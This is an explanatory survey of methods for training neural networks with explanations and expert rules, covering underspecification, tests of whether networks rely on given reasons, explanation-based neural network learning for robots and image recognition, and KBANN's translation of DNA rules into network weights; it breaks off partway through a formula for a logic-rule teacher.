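# Training neural networks with human explanations and rules, from explanation-based neural network learning onward

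## What it means to teach a network with explanations

Learning from explanations is a branch of machine learning in which a program is given the correct answer to each example and some information about why that answer is correct. Researchers have tried it on neural networks since 1992, using explanations including mathematical slopes, expert rules, highlighted words, written sentences and, recently, whole documents of principles. They hope that a network given reasons as well as answers will need fewer examples, or will keep answering correctly when circumstances change. The network may not use the reasons it is given, and it is often hard to tell whether it does.

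### Networks, labels and slopes

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, the input features (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph), and outputs one or more numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. To train a network, people collect inputs and attach a label to each one, which is the answer they want. A loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. For a numerical answer, the loss is often the squared difference (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the output for input x and y is the label. For a choice among classes, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. The training program then changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This is called gradient descent.

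The input gradient, or slope, measures how a network's output changes when its inputs change and its weights stay fixed. For one feature xᵢ, the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is the change in the output divided by the tiny change in xᵢ that caused it. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) treat large slopes as a sign that changing those features would change the prediction.

### What labels leave open

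Suppose a small network with two features computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The correct label is always x₁, but x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. When both features equal t, the output is (w₁ + w₂)t and the label is t, so the squared loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²t², which is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), which represent the true rule, fit perfectly, but so do (0, 1), (½, ½) and (3, −2). On the input (1, 0), where the features differ, the output is w₁, so these four networks output 1, 0, ½ and 3, and only the first is correct.

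More data of the same kind doesn't help, because every new example repeats the same equation. The usual check on held-out examples doesn't help either. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes the general point that a model's predictions on the training distribution cannot distinguish between functions that all do nearly as well as possible there. In this example, the starting weights determine which function the network learns. The two features are equal, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its initial value. Training that begins at weights a and b ends at w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2, and a and b are usually chosen at random.

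D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a training procedure underspecified. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which describes the two-feature example. They retrained full-scale systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The retrained systems scored about the same on familiar data but differed on tests built to probe particular behaviours. The effect can be drastic when data are scarce. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained networks on 50 simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, and cats, which had round ones. Pairs of networks trained on the same drawings agreed on 56% of the test images, where chance alone would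 give about 50%. With 500 drawings they agreed on 78%. When the training also used a mask marking the part of the head that distinguishes the two animals, they agreed on 93% with only 50 drawings.

Ross and colleagues made tiny coloured images that could be classified equally well by two rules: whether the four corners matched, and whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Their network learned the corner rule on every restart. A network can thus consistently learn one rule over others that fit the data equally well, and people would not necessarily choose the same one.

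In a harder case, the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. Ross and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia patients that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care from the start. Asthma was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In the two-feature example, an explanation only has to decide between rules that fit equally well, but a network that followed an explanation against using asthma would fit the training data somewhat worse.

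### Answers to a why-question

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He adds that such questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. The answer to why Elizabeth opened the door depends on whether the alternative was leaving it shut or Michael opening it. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the other labels are natural alternatives. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) apply the idea to training data, treating an explanation as whatever one might collect by asking a person, "Why does data point x have label y?" The rest of this report uses the word in that sense, whether the answer comes from a person, existing knowledge of the domain or another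 model.

In much of machine learning, an explanation goes in the opposite direction, from the model to people, and describes how the model reached its output. It is faithful if it reflects what the model did, and plausible if it matches what people would say. A person's reason for a label isn't evidence of how a network arrived at it, so human highlights can be used to judge only plausibility, as Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) note in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 collections of explanations.

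Explanations come in several forms, and the two-feature example can show four of them:

- Slopes: the label rises at rate 1 with x₁ and at rate 0 with x₂.
- A rule: the label equals x₁, whatever x₂ may be.
- A highlight: a mark on x₂ to show that it does not matter.
- A written explanation: "The label copies the first number; the second matched it by accident."

They carry different amounts of information. The highlight removes x₂, and the labels then fix w₁ at 1. A highlight that marked x₁ as important would achieve almost nothing, because it would exclude only w₁ = 0. It would not rule out the weights (½, ½), which also use x₁. This is a problem in practice because Wiegreffe and Marasović found that instructions to annotators typically ask for a short highlight that is enough to justify the label, not one that covers all the evidence, so an unmarked word may still be relevant.

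Written explanations can also supply knowledge that highlights cannot. One example pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with the claim that the dog is running around its yard, and the label is "contradiction". A highlight could mark "track" and "yard", but the written explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", adds a fact that appears in neither sentence. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) treats this as the main limit of highlights, which can show which parts of the input matter but cannot convey world knowledge or causal mechanisms. Explanations also take longer to collect than labels. In one study the survey cites, annotators who marked highlights took twice as long as those who only gave labels. A person who can label an example correctly may also explain it badly.

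### Target, input and prior

A network has no obvious slot for a reason. Hase and Bansal sort the methods by where in the training problem the explanation goes in. Write X for the inputs, Y for the labels and θ for all the weights together. Training looks for the θ that is most probable given the data, where

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ).

The factor p(Y | X, θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the labels when it reads the inputs. The factor p(θ), the prior, expresses which weights are favoured before any label comes in. An explanation can join Y as a target, join X as an input, or shape p(θ). With the race dog, the three roles look like this:

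- **Target.** The network has to output "contradiction" and also write the sentence about race tracks, and the loss counts mistakes in both.
- **Input.** The network reads the sentence about race tracks together with the pair, and then gives the label.
- **Prior.** A person marks the word "white" as irrelevant, and the training program adds a charge to the loss whenever that word has a large slope, so that networks which lean on the dog's colour lose favour.

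Each role has its own weakness. Using an explanation as a target may leave the predicted labels unchanged, since the loss does not require the network to use the explanation when choosing a label. Hase and Bansal surveyed attempts to use written explanations this way and found none that had improved performance on the task itself by early 2021, though some later work reports gains. An explanation used as an input must be available at prediction time, when there is usually nobody to write one, so Hase and Bansal retrieved explanations of past examples instead. An input explanation can also reveal the label, and they warn that where this label leakage occurs, the work of human labelling can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. An explanation used as a prior must be translated into a preference among weights. "x₂ does not matter" translates easily into a preference for small w₂, but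 it is far from obvious how to translate a sentence about race tracks.

A teacher can often deliver the same information through more than one of these roles. Hase and Bansal illustrate this with a simple regression, in which a teacher can lead a student to any estimate by either adding one labelled example or changing the prior. The same is true of the two features. Adding the input (1, 0) with label 1 to the training data forces w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and so does a prior that favours small w₂.

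### Reliance, and four ways to test for it

A network relies on an explanation if its answers change when the reason given in the explanation changes. A network with weights (1, 0) relies on the explanation "the label copies x₁", while one with weights (0, 1) does not, even though both have a perfect training score. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a network relies on an explanation. A correct answer also doesn't show that the reasoning written with it is valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of models trained on worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, invalid steps accompanied 0.5% of the correct answers at a reasoning depth of 15 and 31.6% at a depth of 23.

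The **random-explanation control** repeats the training with meaningless explanations instead of real ones. If the network still improves as much, the content of the explanations did not produce the improvement. A common cause in such cases is regularisation, meaning anything in training that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found that systems that answer questions about images improved as much when trained with random image regions as with regions people had marked. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, reports that networks trained on written reasoning steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as networks trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. But in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*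 (2021), simulated agents given explanations drawn at random did no better than agents given none.

The result of replacing explanations with meaningless text depends on the text used. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rate conversations for naturalness and give reasons, using reasons written by larger models. They then replaced those reasons with several kinds of random words. Random dictionary words gave limited benefit, and none on some test sets. Words sampled from the real explanations according to their frequency kept between a fifth and three fifths of the reduction in error, depending on the test set. The real explanations did best throughout. The sampled words still contain the vocabulary of the task, so the remaining gain is not all due to regularisation. Swapping explanations between examples calls for similar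 caution. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that swaps within a dataset had mixed effects, while explanations from another domain consistently did harm. If a gain disappears when the explanations are replaced, their content mattered to training, but this doesn't show that the trained network's answers depend on the stated reason.

A **shifted test** breaks a link that held in training. For the two features, the input (1, 0) is such a test. Ross and colleagues put a grey patch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade gave away the digit in training but was random in the test, and a network trained on labels alone scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. Tao and Shokri built test sets that kept only the intended reason, by removing the bodies of the foxes and cats to leave bare triangles and circles. Networks trained on 100 labelled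 drawings got 62% of these right, against 81% for networks that were also given the masks. Such a test can show that a network does not depend on the particular shortcut it breaks, but not what the network depends on instead. A network may also score higher without using the intended reason. The image-question systems of Shrestha and colleagues made their gains on a shifted test, where the usual answers to each type of question differed from those in training. Anything that weakened the network's memory of the usual answers raised the score, even explanations that marked random regions.

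**Altering the reason at prediction time** is the test that comes closest to the definition of reliance. When the reason is a feature of the input, the tester changes that feature and checks whether the answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use this test to score how much a network depends on a shortcut, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. They paste the shortcut into images that the network does not already put in a given class, and the score is the share that it then moves into that class. They took a score above 0.85 as proof of dependence and one below 0.1 as grounds to rule it out. When the reason is a piece of text, the tester edits the text. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) does this on tasks where a fixed procedure computes the decision from a written rubric, checklist or proof. Each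 edit therefore leads to exactly one correct decision, which a model that relies on the text should reach. *RFEval* (2026) also requires the stated reasoning and the answer to agree, both before and after the intervention.

Editing an explanation to see whether the answer changes works only if the explanation comes before the answer. A network that learned to write explanations only as an extra target may produce them after its answer, when edits can no longer affect it. Label leakage can also make the results misleading. If an explanation nearly names the label, a network that copies the label from the text will follow every edit without using the reason given.

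Maps of feature importance are the easiest evidence to produce and the weakest. A map colours each part of an input by how much it seems to matter, often measured by the size of its slope. For the two-feature network the map is exact, because the slopes are the weights. In a deep network the slopes vary from input to input and can be too small to be informative where the network is confident. Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of map on networks after using their score to establish what each network depended on. The maps could reveal a visible shortcut that the investigator already had in mind, but they did poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, and they sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the network did not use. In a study with 200 participants, people who did not know what to look for could not detect the problem with any of the methods they were given.

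Better maps do not reliably mean better networks either. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on medical images with masks drawn by experts. Several of the methods improved accuracy on shifted tests, but the improvement was not strongly related to how well the maps matched the masks. In one of their artificial tasks, the network had to count crosses while a box in the corner indicated the answer. One version trained only on images in which the pixels outside the crosses had been shuffled, so it could not learn about the box. It counted correctly when the box became misleading, yet its maps still highlighted the box. Also, when the training itself penalises slopes in the wrong places, a tidy slope map shows only that the penalty reduced those slopes, not that the network changed what it bases its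 answers on.

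## Explanation-based neural network learning: fitting slopes as well as values

Explanation-based learning began in the 1980s with programs that worked by logic. Most learning programs of the time searched many examples for common features. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described a method that learns a general rule from a single example, provided that someone has first written a domain theory, a set of rules and facts describing how the domain works. In 1992 Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun applied the idea to neural networks, replacing the written rules with trained networks and the logical proofs with slopes.

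### Proofs from hand-written rules

One of the examples that Mitchell and colleagues worked through is learning when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program starts with a definition: stacking x on y is safe if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. It also gets one positive example, a red box on a blue end table, with the volume of the box (1), its density (0.1) and the owners of both objects. According to the domain theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default. The program then takes two steps:

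1. **Explain.** It proves from the domain theory that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe.
2. **Generalise.** It works backwards through the proof to find general conditions under which every step would still hold. The result is a new rule: stacking x on y is safe if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5.

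The proof does not use the colours or the owners, so the rule omits them. A program that only compared examples would have to consider a vast number of simpler, irrelevant features before it tried the product of two measurements. The new rule covers only end tables, so it is narrower than the original definition, but the program can check it directly against an object's measurements.

An example is useful even when the domain theory already implies the rule. Mitchell and colleagues give the case of a program that learns what cups look like from a definition of what cups do (they are liftable, stable and open at the top). Without examples, the program would have to work out every possible design for a cup, including many that nobody has ever made. An example directs it to a kind of cup that exists.

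The method needs a domain theory good enough to support a proof, which Mitchell and colleagues admit is unrealistic for most real problems. No theory of economics can prove why a particular share doubled in price. The rules of chess determine in principle whether an opening move is good, but the proof is far too long to compute. A theory can also contradict itself. If the density and volume of the end table are known, the stacking theory may give it two different weights.

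DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, show how an approximately correct theory can fail. Suppose the theory counts any light object with a handle as liftable, because suitcases are. It will then accept a cup with a suitcase handle across the top, like a small pail, even though the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. They suggested that a program could trace such a failure to the responsible part of the proof and narrow the rule there, but they knew of no system that did so.

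### From proofs to derivatives

Mitchell and Thrun's *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* presents explanation-based neural network learning (EBNN), a method designed to tolerate errors in its domain theory and to work without a person having to write that theory. The paper applies it to a robot that has to learn which actions to take.

At each moment the robot is in a state s, a list of numbers such as its distance from the goal and the angle to it. It takes an action a, which brings it to a new state, and at the end of the episode it receives a reward R. It has to learn a function Q(s, a) that estimates the reward to expect after taking action a in state s. With a good Q, it can take the action with the highest value. Ordinary training would fit Q only to the rewards the robot has observed.

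In EBNN the robot also has a domain theory, made up of one neural network for each action. Each of these networks, called an action model and written Mₐ, predicts the state that will follow if the robot takes action a. The robot can train its action models on earlier experience from other tasks, because the effect of turning left does not depend on where the robot is trying to go. Suppose that it has just taken actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ from states s₁, s₂ and s₃ and received the reward R. EBNN then goes through three steps:

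1. **Explain.** The program runs the action models over the episode after the fact, predicting each new state and finally the reward.
2. **Analyse.** It calculates how much the predicted reward would change if each feature of each state had been slightly different. For the last state, this is the slope of the last action model. For earlier states, the chain rule of calculus multiplies the slopes of the models along the way:

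   ∇R at s₃ = ∂M₃/∂s₃
   ∇R at s₂ = ∂M₃/∂s₃ · ∂M₂/∂s₂
   ∇R at s₁ = ∂M₃/∂s₃ · ∂M₂/∂s₂ · ∂M₁/∂s₁

M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the models for the three actions, and M₃ also predicts the reward.
3. **Learn.** It adjusts Q to match both the observed reward and these slopes.

For example, suppose each state is a single number. If R rises at rate 0.5 with s₃, and s₃ rises at rate 2 with s₂, then R rises at rate 1 with s₂. If each state has several features, a feature that has no effect on what follows gets a slope of zero, much as the colour of the box dropped out of the proof. But a slope also measures *how much* a feature matters, and it can still be useful when it is slightly wrong.

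These explanations come from networks that the learner itself trained earlier, not from a person who tells the robot why an episode went well. The slopes indicate which features of a situation affected the reward, but they can reflect only what the action models have learned from data. EBNN also keeps this knowledge in separate networks, unlike KBANN, an earlier method that builds expert rules into the network that performs the task.

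There is a complication when a robot learns by trial and error. A good move followed by a blunder ends in a poor reward, which would make the good move look bad. Mitchell and Thrun therefore combined EBNN with Q-learning, a standard method in which the target for every step except the last is

γ · [(1 − λ) · (highest Q available in the next state) + λ · (target for the action actually taken next)].

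The numbers γ and λ are both between 0 and 1. The number γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much the target depends on what the robot did next rather than on the best it could have done. The program gets the target slopes by differentiating this formula, so they depend on the current estimate of Q as well as on the action models.

### Fitting values and slopes together

When Q is a neural network, training minimises a loss with two parts. Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, writes it as a sum over the training examples:

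E = Σ (E_value + η · E_slope).

E_value measures how far the network's output is from the target value, E_slope measures how far its slopes are from the target slopes, and η sets the balance between them.

The slope term comes from Tangent Prop, an algorithm that Patrice Simard and colleagues published in 1992. *Learning One More Thing* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1994) describes how Simard's group used it to recognise hand-printed letters. A small shift or rotation doesn't change which letter an image shows, so the group set the target slopes in those directions to zero by hand. EBNN fits slopes in the same way, but it calculates the target slopes from learned models, and they can take any value.

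A small example shows what slopes add. Suppose the true function is x², and the learner sees only its values at x = 1 and x = 3, which are 1 and 9. A straight line through these two points predicts 5 at x = 2, but the true value is 4. If the learner also sees the slopes at the two points, which are 2 and 6, then only one polynomial of degree three or less fits both the values and the slopes. That polynomial is x² itself, so it correctly predicts 4 at x = 2.

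Wrong slopes can make predictions worse, though. If the learner swapped the two slopes, using 6 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 3, the cubic would predict 6 at x = 2, which is further from the true value than the straight line's prediction.

A slope measures how the network's answer changes with its input, so training the network to match a target slope directly constrains that relationship, whereas a network can learn to write an explanation as an additional output without changing how it answers. Training matches the slopes only at the training examples, and the network may still behave differently between them.

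### Weighting a slope by the model's accuracy

Since action models learn from limited data, some of their slopes will be wrong. Mitchell and Thrun's remedy relies on the fact that the program can check the explanation against what happened. After each step of an episode it knows both the state that the model predicted and the state that the robot reached. It calculates an accuracy for the step:

accuracy = 1 − (prediction error) / (largest possible prediction error).

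The slope at a given state depends on every model used from that state to the end of the episode, so the program multiplies the accuracies of the models' predictions at those steps. If they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the slope gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 times the weight of the observed value. A perfect domain theory gives a weight of 1 however long the episode is. With an imperfect one, the weight shrinks as the chain of predictions grows, and a single completely wrong prediction reduces it to zero.

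This rule, which they named LOB*, assumes that a model that predicts well also has accurate slopes, which isn't necessarily true. In the x² example, the line 4x − 3 gives exactly the right values at x = 1 and x = 3, but its slope is 4 at both points, where the true slopes are 2 and 6. Mitchell and Thrun called the rule a heuristic and left open how generally it would work.

### The simulated robot

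Mitchell and Thrun tested EBNN on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal from any starting point without hitting the walls or an obstacle. The robot had noise-free readings of its distance and angle to the goal and the obstacle, and it could take five actions. They trained nine versions of the domain theory, using between 5 and 8,192 examples for each action model. They then compared EBNN under each version with Q-learning without a domain theory, measuring how often the robot succeeded from new starting points.

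EBNN learned from fewer episodes than plain Q-learning, but its advantage shrank as the domain theories got worse, until the two did about equally well. Mitchell and Thrun also repeated the runs without the accuracy weighting, and they say the difference shows how important the weighting is. All these results are learning curves averaged over only three runs, so small differences between neighbouring curves mean little.

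In these runs, the program represented Q by storing every training example with its slopes, rather than by training a neural network as the method's name suggests. To evaluate a new state, it found the three nearest stored examples and fitted a quadratic surface to their values and slopes. Mitchell and Thrun had found that this worked better here than Tangent Prop. The action models were neural networks, so the experiment shows that slopes from a trained network can help a learner, but it does not show that a second network can make good use of them.

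EBNN needs less data on a new task, but its domain theory has to be trained on data collected beforehand. The best domain theory was trained on 8,192 examples for each of five actions, a total of 40,960 examples that plain Q-learning did not use. Collecting this data can be worthwhile for a robot that will face many tasks in the same surroundings, because it can use the same action models for all of them.

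### A real robot

Thrun's 1994 experiments used a neural network for Q as well. The robot, Xavier, had 24 sonar sensors, a laser range finder and a camera, and it had to drive up to a marker in a laboratory. Every three seconds it chose one of seven actions, from sharp turns to driving straight ahead. The reward was +100 if Xavier stopped in front of the marker and −100 if it lost sight of the marker.

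With the action models, Xavier learned to reach a marker in a fixed place in fewer than 19 episodes, compared with 24 without them. When the marker could be anywhere, it needed fewer than 25 episodes with the models and fewer than 35 without.

The difference was much larger when Thrun changed the conditions after training. In one test he moved a marker that had always been in the same place. In another he blocked the robot's path with large obstacles, which it had not encountered while learning the task. Under the new conditions, the robot consistently failed if it had learned without action models but succeeded more than 90% of the time if it had learned with them.

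This shifted test suggests that Xavier learned something more general from the slopes than a route to one spot. But the action models had been trained on up to 3,000 examples from about 700 episodes, while each learning experiment lasted only 25 to 40 episodes. Almost all of those examples were by-products of other experiments with the same robot, so the models may already have been trained on markers in other places. The robot that failed had no access to that data in any form. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of slopes from the benefit of having more data.

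### Telling a shoe from a pair of glasses

In a 1994 study of object recognition, Thrun and Mitchell used a different kind of domain theory. They took 100 colour photographs of each of seven objects and reduced them to 10 by 10 pixels. The task was to tell a shoe from a pair of glasses after training on very few pictures of either. The domain theory was a network that took two pictures and predicted whether they showed the same object. They trained it on the other five objects: a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a can and a book.

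To explain why a picture shows a shoe, the program uses a comparison network to compare it with a known picture of a shoe. It then calculates the slope of the network's output with respect to each feature of the first picture. Features that do not affect an object's identity, such as its position, should have slopes near zero. The program then trains a separate classifier on both the labels and these slopes.

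With one picture of each object, ordinary training classified 59.7% of the pictures correctly and EBNN 74.8%, where guessing would give 50%. With two pictures of each, the scores were 64.8% and 82.9%. These are averages over 100 runs, so they are much more reliable than the results from the simulated robot. Both EBNN scores also beat the domain theory itself, a comparison network that judged only 67.0% of cases correctly on the new objects. A network trained with explanations from an imperfect domain theory can therefore become more accurate than that theory. The accuracy weighting didn't help here, as EBNN scored 74.1% with it.

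In one pair of training pictures, the shoe and the glasses happened to be in different places. With ordinary training, the classifier relied mainly on position and got 52.5% of the test pictures right. When it was also trained on slopes from the comparison network's explanation, it was much less sensitive to position and got 85.5% right.

A later comparison asked whether slopes were a better way to use the other five objects than the alternatives. Thrun, in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, tested EBNN against six other methods on the same pictures, again averaging over 100 runs:

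| Method | Learns from the other five objects | Correct with 2 training pictures | Correct with 20 training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | No | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| Distance-weighted average of examples | No | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary network training | No | 59.7% | 88.4% |
| One network trained on all the objects together | Yes | 62.1% | Not reported |
| Weighted average, with learned features | Yes | 74.4% | 81.7% |
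| Comparison network used directly | Yes | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| EBNN | Yes | 74.8% | 90.8% |

With two pictures, EBNN did no better than using the comparison network directly or than a simple averaging method with learned features. The benefit came from having knowledge from the other objects, and slopes were one of several good ways to pass it on. With 20 pictures, ordinary training had nearly caught up with EBNN and had overtaken direct use of the comparison network. Thrun points out that a classifier fitted to both labels and slopes can override a misleading slope once it has enough labelled examples.

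### Chess

Thrun took on a harder test, chess, in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*. His program, NeuroChess, learned to evaluate positions from the final results of games. Its domain theory was a network trained on 120,000 expert games to predict the board two half-moves later (one move by each player). Thrun gives the example of a knight fork, in which an enemy knight attacks the king and queen at once. A program that learns only from results has to see many such forks to learn that the queen's position matters and the number of weak pawns does not. A network that predicts the loss of the queen could supply that information through its slopes.

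Thrun measured progress by playing against GNU-Chess, with both sides using the same search method. In the main comparison, both looked two half-moves ahead. The slopes did not help at first. After 500 games, the version trained without slopes had won 35 and the version trained with them only 13. By game 1,000 the version with slopes was ahead, and after 2,400 games it had won 316, still only about 13%, compared with 239 for the version without. When GNU-Chess searched to depth 4, the version with slopes won 11 games and the version without won 3.

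NeuroChess also learned a shortcut that tended to make it bring its queen to the centre in the first few moves, which is usually a mistake. Strong players put the queen there only when it is safe, so a central queen was associated with winning in the expert games. Thrun traced the error to the heavy use of expert games in training the evaluation network, and the error disappeared when the program played more games against itself. The slopes had not prevented it. The network that produced them had also learned from expert games, so it had probably seen few games in which a central queen turned out badly.

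### Whether the slopes themselves made the difference

None of these experiments included a random-explanation control, though the nine domain theories of the simulated robot come close to one. An action model trained on 5 examples has learned very little, so many of its slopes must be badly wrong. If the gain came from regularisation alone, the worst theories should have helped about as much as the best. They did not, which is evidence that the content of the slopes mattered.

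Thrun and Mitchell (1993), in *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*, present this gradual decline as robustness to errors in the domain theory. This robustness is a practical advantage over a logical proof, which one false rule can ruin. But the decline is weaker evidence about reliance than it looks, because the accuracy weighting produces much of it automatically. When a model predicts badly, its slopes get a weight near zero and EBNN turns into ordinary learning. The runs without the weighting are more informative. If the weighting was as important there as Mitchell and Thrun say, bad slopes at full strength must have done damage, which could happen only if the learner was following them.

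The shoe experiments give some further evidence against regularisation as the main cause. Ordinary training did overfit slightly, with accuracy peaking at 61.3% early in training and then falling to 59.7%, but stopping at the peak would have recovered only 1.6 points of EBNN's 15.1-point lead. EBNN's accuracy also depended on which slopes it used. It was 66.4% when Thrun and Mitchell took slopes only from comparing each picture with itself, 71.8% when they took them only from comparing different pictures, and 74.8% when they mixed the two.

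The results above concern what the network learned from during training, and there is weaker evidence that the trained network relies on the explanation. Thrun and Mitchell found that the slopes for colour were about twice as large on average as those for brightness, so colour was the most important feature in the explanations. When they repeated the experiment without colour, EBNN's lead over ordinary training fell from 15.1 points to 5.5. Without brightness, EBNN scored 76.3%, slightly more than with all the information. The gain therefore came largely through colour. But because they removed colour from the data before retraining, the experiment measures how useful colour is for learning the task. A direct test of reliance would have changed the colour or position of the shoe in pictures shown to an already trained classifier.

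## Expert rules built into a network or taught to it

In EBNN, the explanations come from networks that learned from data. Many fields have knowledge in a handier form, as rules that experts have written down. A biologist can list the patterns of letters that mark the start of a gene. A linguist can point out that in a sentence like "the acting is good but the plot is dull", the words after "but" usually decide whether the whole sentence is favourable. Researchers have given such rules to neural networks in two main ways. Some translate the rules into a network's starting weights, and others train an ordinary network towards outputs that fit the rules. These rules are formal, unlike the sentences that later systems parse into rules or the written principles that companies now use to train language models.

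### Rules as starting weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a method that turns a set of rules into a network and then trains the network on labelled examples. The rules can be incomplete or partly wrong, because training can correct them. They must consist of plain true-or-false statements, and no conclusion may depend on itself.

Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and subtracts a threshold. It then puts the total z through the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which is close to 1 when z is large and close to 0 when z is very negative. KBANN creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules. A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and a condition that must be false gets a weight of −4. The threshold is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Towell and Shavlik chose 4 because it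 worked well in practice.

Take the rule "A holds if B, C and D hold and E does not". Three conditions must be true, so the threshold is 4 × 2.5 = 10:

| Situation | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | Output for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D true, E false | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B and D true, C and E false | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B, C, D and E all true | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |

If several rules lead to the same conclusion, each rule with more than one condition gets its own unit. These units connect with weights of 4 to the conclusion's unit, which has a threshold of 2, so one active unit is enough to activate the conclusion.

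At this point the network gives the same answers as the rules. KBANN then adds any input features that the rules leave out but an expert thinks relevant, fills in the missing connections between neighbouring layers with weights near zero, and trains all the weights by gradient descent. The extra connections let the network learn what the experts missed.

The rules act as a prior here by setting the weights from which training starts. In the two-feature example, the rule "the label copies x₁" translates into starting weights of 1 and 0. These correct weights already fit every training example, so training leaves them unchanged. But nothing keeps the weights near the rules when fitting the labels moves them away. Towell and Shavlik tried a penalty on moving away from the starting weights, but they left it out of the experiments they reported.

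### Promoters in DNA

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where the protein that copies the gene attaches. Towell and Shavlik had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and a set of rules taken from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter needs one pattern about 35 letters before the start of the gene, another about 10 letters before it (TATAAT, for example), and further patterns that indicate a suitable overall shape. The rules were useless as a classifier because they were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences.

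They were still a good place to start training. The catalogue entry for the data, *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* by Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier (1987), lists results from a test in which each program classified every sequence after training on the other 105. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network 8, a biologist's technique 12, and a program that builds decision trees 19. Towell and Shavlik found KBANN's four-sequence advantage over the ordinary network statistically significant, but their repeated runs varied the order of the examples and the starting weights, not the DNA.

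The learning curves are stronger evidence. With few examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

KBANN also had a large advantage with few examples on a second DNA problem, finding the boundaries of the segments that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. But after training on the largest set, about 2,400 examples, it was two points worse than the ordinary network. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules for this problem contained too little information, or that the rules kept the network from reaching a better solution far from the one the experts proposed.

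### What the rules contributed

A network translated from rules differs from an ordinary one in both its layout and its weights, and either could explain the gain. When Towell and Shavlik kept the promoter network's layout but randomized its weights, the gain disappeared. They also tried ordinary networks connected at first only to the DNA positions that the rules mention, adding the missing connections a few at a time. The best of these performed better than a fully connected network but significantly worse than KBANN. Knowing which positions matter therefore accounts for some of the gain, and the rest seems to depend also on the rules' intermediate conclusions.

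They also damaged the rules on purpose. When they reversed 30% of the conditions, so that a required letter became a forbidden one or the other way round, KBANN did worse than the ordinary network. It still did better than the ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two real ones. Adding whole random rules also had little effect, but this is weak evidence of robustness, because a random rule with four conditions matches only about one sequence in 256. The result for reversed conditions is more informative, because reversing them should have mattered much less if the rules had helped only by regularisation.

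A trained KBANN network cannot be following the original rules exactly, since those rules reject every promoter. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik extracted new rules from trained KBANN networks and found that these closely matched the networks' accuracy. A revised set of rules can therefore describe what the trained network does, but matching accuracy does not prove that the network reaches each answer in the same way.

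### A teacher built from a rule

KBANN requires a network designed around the rules. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) wanted a method that would work with any network. Their main example was classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with one rule: a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B.

Suppose the network gives label y the probability p(y|x) for sentence x. Hu and colleagues build a second set of probabilities, which they call the teacher:

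q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(−C(1 − r(x, y))).

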